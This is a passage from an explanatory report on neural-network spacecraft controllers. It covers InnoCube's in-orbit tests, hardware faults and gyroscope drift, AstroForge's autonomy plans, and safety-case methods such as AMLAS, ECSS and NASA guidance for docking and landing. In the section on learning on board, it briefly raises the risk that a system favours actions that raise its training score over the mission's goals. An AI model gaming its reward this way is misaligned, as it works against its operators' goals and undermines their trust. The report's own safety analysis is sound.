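In one December experiment, the retrained network made seven manoeuvres. The first started from the satellite's current orientation, and the other six were the same 120-degree turn. In another experiment, it made six different manoeuvres. Djebko and colleagues repeated both sequences in simulation and with InnoCube's standard controller in orbit. The table shows how many manoeuvres brought every axis within 1 degree of the target for at least 15 seconds, and how long they took to get there.

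| Sequence | Network in orbit | Network in simulation | Standard controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven manoeuvres, mostly the same turn | 7 of 7, in 44–96 s | 7 of 7, in 14–38 s | 3 of 7, in 66–74 s |
| Six different manoeuvres | 6 of 6, in 52–124 s | 6 of 6, in 26–96 s | 2 of 6, in 78 s and 134 s |

The network reached the target every time, which is a convincing result for this task on this satellite. It took an average of 75 seconds in orbit, compared with 42 in simulation, so the simulator predicted the final accuracy much better than the time needed to reach it. The satellite also had to hold each position only briefly, in some recorded cases for 24 seconds before the next manoeuvre began.

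The comparison with the standard controller is weak evidence about whether learning is better than conventional control. InnoCube's original mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees for laser measurements and about 90 degrees for its navigation antennas, so nobody had tuned that controller for high precision. The network had also been trained to reach the 1-degree threshold used in the comparison. When Djebko and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees for the first sequence and 2 degrees for the second, the standard controller met it on every manoeuvre. It also moved the satellite more smoothly than the network did.

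Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intend to compare performance directly. To support their case against conventional controllers, they would need to tune one for the same 1-degree target and record how long the tuning took.

### Faults that the simulation left out

InnoCube's reaction wheels behaved much worse than the simulated ones. After the satellite switched them on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond, and the delay varied between wheels. On 13 December, the three wheels started one after another, but the network still reached its target in 58 seconds.

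The wheels could also stop responding when they were almost stationary. On 8 December, one wheel did not respond to the network's commands for several seconds and then suddenly changed speed. This happened twice in a row, and the manoeuvre took 132 seconds. In a separate wheel test, a reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's orientation did not change, so the jump was a measurement error.

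The network had not trained on any of these faults, but it could cope because it received new measurements every second and none of the faults lasted long. After finding the faults, Djebko and colleagues still left them out of the simulation to show that the network could adapt without further training. For an operational mission, it would be safer to add the known faults to the simulator and test how long a wheel can stop before the network loses control.

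The satellite was also unexpectedly magnetic, so Earth's magnetic field constantly exerted a torque on it. The team used the magnetorquers to cancel most of this effect, but one set of coils was too weak to cancel it fully on the worst axis. About 24 percent of the magnetism on that axis remained, just within the 25 percent error that the retraining had allowed for.

The remaining torque was weak. In a magnetic field of 40 microtesla, a plausible value for this orbit, it would be at most about 4 millionths of a newton metre, less than a hundredth of what the wheels could produce under their limits. But a wheel resisting a steady torque has to keep spinning faster, and in the worst case, 15 minutes of this would use up almost the full speed allowance of the most restricted wheel. The short experiments therefore avoided a problem that a network in continuous use would have to solve. Djebko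 and colleagues plan to test this next, with longer experiments in which the network also controls the magnetorquers.

### Where was the satellite really pointing?

InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. For most manoeuvres, the team assigned a chosen value to the satellite's current orientation, and the software tracked changes from that value by adding up the gyroscopes' measurements of its rate of turn. The network's 1-degree accuracy is therefore relative to the starting value and does not show how closely the satellite faced a particular star or point on Earth.

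A small gyroscope error can build up quickly. After launch, the team calculated that one gyroscope axis was wrong by 0.76 degrees per second. Left uncorrected, this would have added 87 degrees of error during the 114-second manoeuvre in October. Even an error of 0.02 degrees per second, similar to the variation on one axis in vacuum-chamber tests, would have added more than 2 degrees.

The test is still valid for the controller, which was meant to follow the measurements it received, but LeLaR tested only part of what a satellite needs to point a camera. If the gyroscopes had drifted by 2 degrees, the recorded error could still have been below 1 degree, because the same drifting measurements were used to guide the network and evaluate its performance.

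### Which flight was first?

Djebko and colleagues call LeLaR the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The claim is plausible if it refers only to a satellite flying on its own. The APIARY network had already steered an Astrobee robot in May 2025, but that test took place inside the Space Station. The earlier HOPAS project never tested its full system in orbit.

AFRL describes its flight as a "pivotal shift" from AI that manages sensors and payloads to AI that commands a spacecraft's orientation. It announced the flight almost nine months after LeLaR's first test but did not give the flight's date. Hobbs and colleagues credit the Würzburg team with demonstrating a network that controls a satellite's wheels and magnetorquers, while their own flight demonstrated a network that selects where the satellite should turn.

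Shield AI (2026) says its Hivemind software, which already flew aircraft, ran in orbit for the first time, planning the actions of a satellite owned by the company NOVI. During a 24-hour experiment, the satellite carried out 189 commands from Hivemind after a separate program, SAFE, had approved them. The satellite acted as the leader of a group of six, but the other five were simulated. SmallSat News (2026) reports that Hivemind managed imaging, battery charge and pointing without operators intervening during the flight.

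Advanced Space also uploaded neural-network software for planning manoeuvres to CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft near the Moon. The first experiment accidentally tested how the spacecraft handled a software failure. This may have been more informative than a smooth run, because the LeLaR and US teams reported no such failure.

### AstroForge's plan to fly without commands

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to take its autonomy software, Solo, from shadow mode to full control in two missions. Solo will first run in shadow mode on a deep-space mission called DeepSpace-2. It will then fly a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in Earth orbit "without a single command from the ground" after separation from the rocket, according to a company announcement of 22 September 2026 quoted in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026).

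AstroForge says no mission has done this before. Taken literally, the claim is too broad, because Sputnik 1 had no way to receive commands in 1957. But Sputnik 1 only broadcast a signal, so it had very little to decide. Autonomy-1 would be a more significant achievement if it had to choose between tasks and recover from faults by itself.

Neither mission had flown by mid-November 2026. In *We Built the Spacecraft*, AstroForge's chief executive, Gialich, had expected DeepSpace-2 to launch in the fourth quarter of 2026. It was due to share a rocket with IM-3, a lunar lander from Intuitive Machines. But Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* both put that launch in March or April 2027. If DeepSpace-2 is still on the same rocket and Autonomy-1 keeps to its 2027 date, AstroForge will have at most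 ten months to learn from the shadow-mode flight.

The two missions will also meet different conditions. A satellite in low Earth orbit can pass through Earth's shadow about every hour and a half, which cools it and forces it to run on batteries, while a spacecraft in deep space can stay in sunlight for months. Good decisions by Solo on DeepSpace-2 would therefore be only partial evidence that it would decide well on Autonomy-1. AstroForge would learn more by also running Solo in shadow mode for the first few days in Earth orbit. The flight could still run without ground commands if the software took control at a time set before launch.

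AstroForge lost its previous spacecraft, Odin, in 2025, so it has reason to be careful. Flying without commands would remove the operators as a backup, so a fault that Solo cannot fix could end the mission.

### What turning a satellite shows about docking or landing

These flights are useful preparation for docking and landing. They show that a network trained in simulation can run on a small flight processor and control real hardware despite some unexpected faults. A docking team could reuse much of the software and many of the test methods.

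The evidence about steering transfers less well to docking and landing. Djebko and colleagues judged their network mainly by how accurately it held its final position, because they could not observe or repeat the movement towards it as reliably. That movement matters most in docking and landing, and it is also where LeLaR differed most from its simulation. A lander that brakes too slowly will crash, whereas a satellite that takes twice as long as expected to turn may only lose some observing time.

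The wheel delays show the difference. InnoCube could wait 20 seconds for a wheel to start. In the earlier docking example, a spacecraft 100 metres from its target and closing at 2 metres per second would travel 40 metres in that time. Full braking over the remaining 60 metres would leave it moving at

$$\sqrt{2^2-2\times0.02\times60}\approx1.3\text{ m/s}$$

when it reached the target, more than six times the speed allowed in the docking experiments. A lander 50 metres above the Moon would hit the ground well before its engine started. Thrusters normally respond much faster than InnoCube's wheels, but this shows why recovering from an unexpected fault during a turn says little about recovering from one near a target.

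Neither the LeLaR nor the US network used camera images to find a target, and neither controlled thrusters. Passing the same tests would therefore not establish that a docking network can estimate distance in harsh light, move in all directions and keep enough fuel to retreat.

A satellite could practise some of this safely by approaching a virtual target in empty space. The flight computer would calculate the target's position, and the network would fire real thrusters to reach it. Engineers could then measure delays, fuel use and stopping distance. The virtual target would not test the camera or contact, so those would need separate tests. After the virtual approach, the satellite could circle a real satellite on a safe path, approach to a set distance and retreat.

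Landing is harder to divide into safe steps. A learned system could run in shadow mode while conventional software lands the spacecraft, which would test its height estimates on real images and dust. But each mission would provide only one descent, and engineers would not see how the spacecraft responds to the network's commands. They could let the network control a small test vehicle on Earth, where they can repeat landings, but Earth has stronger gravity and different air and ground. The network's first complete landing on the Moon or Mars would therefore also be the first time it controlled the last few metres of a descent there.

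## The safety case and the standards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It sets out the reasoning for decisions such as whether simulations, proofs and earlier flights are good enough to let a learned controller approach another spacecraft. Its writers start with one broad claim and split it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

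### A safety case for docking

Suppose a team wants a learned controller to dock one small satellite with another. The top claim of its safety case might be that version 3 of the network can do this without an unacceptable risk of damaging either satellite. The team also has to state the operating conditions, for example that nobody is aboard, the target is not tumbling, the approach starts 100 metres away and the Sun is behind the camera. The argument does not apply outside these conditions.

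The team then lists the hazards and writes at least one sub-claim for each. A full case would also cover fuel, radio contact and the moment of capture. This shortened version uses invented test numbers:

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption not yet tested in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite approaches too fast | The network keeps to the speed limit | 3,000 simulated dockings without a failure | Thrust: the thrusters brake at 0.02 m/s² |
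| The satellite approaches too fast | A filter brakes in time if the network does not | Proof about the filter | Thrust, and also Light, because the filter uses the camera's distance estimate |
| The camera system misjudges the distance | Its error stays below 5 percent | 9,000 laboratory photographs | Light: the laboratory lamp resembles sunlight in orbit |
| The camera system misjudges the distance | A watchdog flags larger errors | Alarm threshold set on 1,000 more photographs | Light |
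| The processor keeps repeating one command | A second board notices and starts a retreat | Faults injected on the ground | Power: no single fault stops both boards |

The simulations and the proof that the satellite will slow down in time both assume the same thrust, so an error in that assumption could undermine both. Suppose the network breaks the speed limit in 1 percent of dockings and the filter misses 1 percent of those cases. If the two failures were independent, a dangerous approach would happen once in 10,000 dockings. But if there is a 2 percent chance that the thrusters are too weak for either to work, the risk is at least 2 percent, which is 200 times as high.

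More simulated dockings would not reduce that risk. The team could instead measure the satellite's braking in orbit during an approach to a virtual target, which would replace the assumption about thrust with evidence.

A rendezvous example from ECSS shows how a safety check can depend on the component it checks. A network estimates the distance to the target from images, and a conventional navigation filter calculates an interval that should contain that distance. If the estimate falls outside the interval, the spacecraft can rely on other sensors or move away. The check is independent only if the filter uses measurements from other sensors. If the filter relies on the network's earlier estimates, a slowly growing error in those estimates can shift the interval too.

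A safety case can also fail because its writers look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Someone outside the team that prepares a learned controller's safety case should therefore look for reasons its top claim might be false.

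### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. For the camera network in the docking example, its six stages would work roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the satellite, its environment and the hazards, then decides which safety requirements the network has to meet.
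2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into measurable targets, such as a distance error below 5 percent in every kind of light that the operating conditions allow.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what the images must cover, then collects separate sets for training, for testing during development and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several networks, record their choices and select one using the development test set.
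5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen network on images that the developers have not seen. They may also try to prove some of its properties.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network, test it within the whole system and plan how to detect and handle its errors in use.

At each stage, the team writes the matching part of the argument and attaches the evidence. If verification fails, the team may have to return to an earlier stage, for example to collect images with more glare.

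The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the same university, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario. It also warns that verification relies on assumptions about the environment that are hard to specify and check. AMLAS requires a team to write down such assumptions, but it cannot show that they are true, for example that the laboratory lamp resembles sunlight.

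York researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system that uses a learned component on small satellites to detect fires. The main hazards were missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place. The researchers describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for a learned component with explicit argument and evidence.

The location hazard shows why scoping matters. A network could mark exactly the right pixels and the alert could still give the wrong location if the satellite's estimate of where its camera is pointing is wrong. From a height of 500 kilometres, a pointing error of 0.1 degrees moves the reported fire by almost 900 metres. Testing the network on labelled images would not reveal this error.

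The wildfire case is a useful precedent for perception but a weaker one for steering, because a docking command changes what the camera sees next and a wildfire alert does not.

### Fitting AMLAS into European reviews

European space projects pass through a series of formal reviews before launch. Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, reports that AMLAS does not fully align with ECSS's verification, validation and review processes. A team could complete all six AMLAS stages and still lack the documents that a review board expects at a given review.

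Aerosafe, which Petrucci presented for the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, extends AMLAS to close this gap. It places the learning, verification and deployment work inside the ECSS reviews. Under Aerosafe, independent assessors, who normally analyse a program's requirements, design and code, also check the data, the model's accuracy and the risks of deploying it.

The amount of assurance work depends on how much harm a failure could do, which ECSS rates from category A (most critical) to D. For category C, Aerosafe calls for basic testing and documentation. Category B adds checks of the dataset and independent assessment of the model. Category A calls for formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. This is very demanding for a neural network that processes camera images, because it has no specification to verify against.

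Petrucci calls Aerosafe "pragmatic and robust" but reports no mission that has used it. Aerosafe has the practical advantage of fitting existing reviews, but its robustness is still unproven.

### What the European handbook asks for

The ECSS handbook assigns learned components to the same categories as other software. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether an approved backup could prevent that effect. The backup can be hardware, other software or an operator procedure.

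| Worst effect of a failure | No approved backup | Approved backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life or of a crewed spacecraft | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major, such as serious damage to the mission's results | C | D |
| Minor | D | Not listed |

The handbook does not cover learned components in category A. It covers a network that could destroy a crewed station only if an approved backup lowers the network to category B. If that backup is software, it becomes category A, so the strictest checks apply to the backup instead of the network. This is sensible for steering, where engineers know how to verify a conventional backup, but it doesn't help where no adequate backup exists.

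ECSS also recommends a failure analysis. Engineers ask what would happen if each function did not run, gave a wrong result or ran at the wrong time. They ask the same about inputs that are missing, incorrect, out of range or in the wrong format. They can do this before the network is trained, because the analysis concerns its inputs and outputs. However, the analysis examines failures mostly one at a time, so it can miss a combination such as a slightly slow processor and a slightly weak thruster.

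The data requirements start from a written description of the system's operating conditions, which the training, validation and test data should all represent. For sets of fewer than 10,000 examples, ECSS suggests using about 70 to 80 percent for training, 10 to 20 percent for validation, which guides choices during development, and 10 percent for the final test. The team should use the test set only once and keep artificially altered copies of images out of it. Church and Nikolian broke this kind of rule by using the test photographs to choose some of their pose estimator's settings.

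Even a properly separated test set can contain dangerously few examples of some conditions. With 5,000 images, the final test would contain 500. If 2 percent of those showed glare, the system would be tested on only ten such images, and getting all ten right would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26 percent in glare. ECSS therefore suggests testing important groups of inputs separately and collecting more examples where necessary.

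The robustness tests cover noisy images, inputs unlike the training data, images altered to mislead the network, and flipped bits in its weights. If engineers compress the network to fit the flight computer, ECSS advises repeating the tests, because compression can change the network's outputs. ECSS also recommends measuring speed, memory and power use on the real hardware.

All of this is guidance. A contract can make an ECSS standard binding on a supplier, but a handbook only gives advice on how to do the work. ECSS notes that the space agencies have no finished standards for AI, so each project defines its own. Two teams could both say they followed the handbook after doing very different amounts of testing.

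ESA is funding a follow-on project, *Verification and Validation Methods for Machine Learning*, as a step towards an industry-wide standard. The Polish company KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space and ESA's technology centre are developing a verification plan and software tools. They aim to try these on anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, camera navigation and the analysis of Earth images. The project's page gives no results, and ESA does not seem to have published any elsewhere. Camera navigation is the most relevant of the three to docking, and probably the hardest to test with real data.

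### NASA's rules and advice

NASA employees must follow NPR 7150.2D, the agency's software engineering requirements (NASA, 2022). This edition expires on 8 March 2027, and NASA does not appear to have issued a revision in 2026.

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, in NASA's software handbook, says that all these requirements also apply to learned software. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case and risk controls. The case has to cover the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. NASA wants it reviewed when a project seeks permission to continue.

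According to the same guidance, "no provable means yet exists" to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles. An authority that approves such a use therefore accepts evidence that falls short of certification, and NASA wants to keep human oversight and independent verification in place. Human oversight is hard to apply to a lander, which touches down before an operator on Earth can react.

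Some of the advice suits spacecraft controllers, such as the warning that training on simulated data adds the simulator's approximations to the network's own, and the point that validation needs data beyond the training and test sets. Other parts, such as defences against malicious prompts and counts of how often a model refuses to answer, are more relevant to chatbots. NASA also asks teams to show that each component of a neural network affects its output. This check replaces ordinary measures of code coverage, but a neuron can pass it and still make the output wrong.

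NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) gives more general advice on data quality, traceability and testing after deployment. It recommends continuous testing on the grounds that AI systems keep learning in use, which the InnoCube and Astrobee networks did not. Continuous testing is still useful for a fixed network, because a worn wheel or darkened camera can make its training out of date.

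### How much risk is acceptable

NASA (2025) published guidance to help it rely less on compliance with prescribed requirements when judging whether risk is acceptable. A safety case suits this change because it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular mission.

NASA already sorts robotic payloads into risk classes from A to D, with A for missions that can tolerate the least risk. Much of the difference in risk tolerance comes from the cost of failure. With a 5 percent chance of failure, the expected loss is $50,000 for a $1 million CubeSat and $125 million for a $2.5 billion rover, and scientists might wait a decade for a replacement rover.

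Money is a poor guide when a failure harms people who did not choose to take the risk. A cheap satellite can destroy an expensive one, and the debris can threaten others for years. These are reasonable starting points for learned steering or planning:

| Mission | Who bears the loss | Evidence and protection to expect |
|---|---|---|
| CubeSat far from other spacecraft | Mainly its owner | Simulations, processor tests, limits on speed and time |
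| Flagship rover | Its funders and the scientists who depend on it | Independent checks of every plan, and a safe way to stop |
| Vehicle near other satellites | Also their owners and later users of the orbit | A verified filter, an independent distance sensor and a tested retreat |
| Vehicle carrying people | The people aboard | All of the above that apply, plus a proven system that can take over in time |

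For vehicles carrying people, NASA requires human-rated software to meet its Class A software requirements and parts of a separate human-rating standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. A successful CubeSat flight can support one sub-claim in the safety case for this software, for example that a processor can run the network on time, but it provides very little evidence that the software would protect a crew.

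### New weights and learning on board

A safety case applies to one version of a network. After an update like LeLaR's, engineers have to go through the evidence and decide what still holds:

| Evidence | After the weights change |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the thrusters or of the processor's resistance to radiation | Keep, if the hardware and its condition are unchanged |
| Proof about a filter that does not use the weights | Keep, if the spacecraft model and safety limits are unchanged |
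| Accuracy tests, closed-loop simulations and proofs about the network | Repeat |
| Watchdog settings based on the network's outputs or internal values | Recalibrate and test |
| Processor tests | Repeat, to check the new file, its timing and its commands |
| Record of successful flights | Start a new count |

ECSS advises keeping earlier versions of the network to help engineers investigate suspicious outputs, and providing a secure way to upload new weights if performance declines. A new version can run in shadow mode beside the old one, then handle a small share of cases before replacing it. An owner of 100 similar satellites could try an update on one. A team with a single docking satellite could begin by using the update for harmless turns, but these would not test it in the final approach.

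A network that keeps learning in orbit is harder to justify than one with fixed weights, because engineers cannot test the version that will dock before launch. They can test the learning procedure on thousands of simulated missions, but the real mission will supply data that none of those simulations contained, and a faulty sensor could cause the network to learn something false.

ECSS leaves on-board training largely outside its guidance and considers it unsuitable for most space systems, except with rather simple models. Training on board needs a lot of computing power, and operators would have to download large amounts of data to check the result. A system might also favour actions that improve its training score over actions that help the mission. ECSS prefers retraining on Earth with selected data sent down from the system.

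A mission that had to learn in orbit could train a copy of its model, freeze the copy's weights and run it in shadow mode before giving it control. This would restore some testing of the final version, though without the hardware and independent assessors available on Earth. A filter whose proof does not depend on the weights would still limit the new version's actions.

### Moving faster or waiting

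Supporters of faster adoption argue that people cannot manage the coming growth in space traffic by hand. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, writes that satellite constellations are becoming too large for human operators to manage easily, and asks whether the industry will let AI help. Hobbs and colleagues also point to satellite servicing and missions around the Moon, where spacecraft need to make quick decisions. They consider their testing methods mature enough to use today, and see a downside to waiting because it does nothing to close the trust gap.

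Goodloe starts from civil aviation, which years of conservative practice have made extraordinarily safe. The public expects new technology to keep it that safe. Goodloe points out that people often trust things they shouldn't, so he focuses on whether a system deserves trust. He holds that this requires a specification precise enough to check, and he warns against giving up such a specification for speed.

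Goodloe also doubts proposals to license a network as regulators license a pilot. Pilots take their exam after years of human experience and often a long apprenticeship in which instructors can reject people who handle a crisis badly. Nobody knows how to measure the equivalent in a network.

The two positions are compatible for a CubeSat that only has to point a sensor, because a computer can check the requirement throughout the flight and a failure would do little harm. They differ much more on learned vision used near another satellite, where the specification Goodloe calls for is missing. Hobbs and colleagues leave the verification of perception to future work, so their case for flying now does not cover this use.

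Goodloe suggests that engineers who cannot specify a learned component may still be able to specify safe operation using other parts of the system. In the docking example, a radar and a verified filter could keep the approach speed safe regardless of the camera network's distance estimate. The team could then gather flight data on the network without relying on it to prevent a collision.
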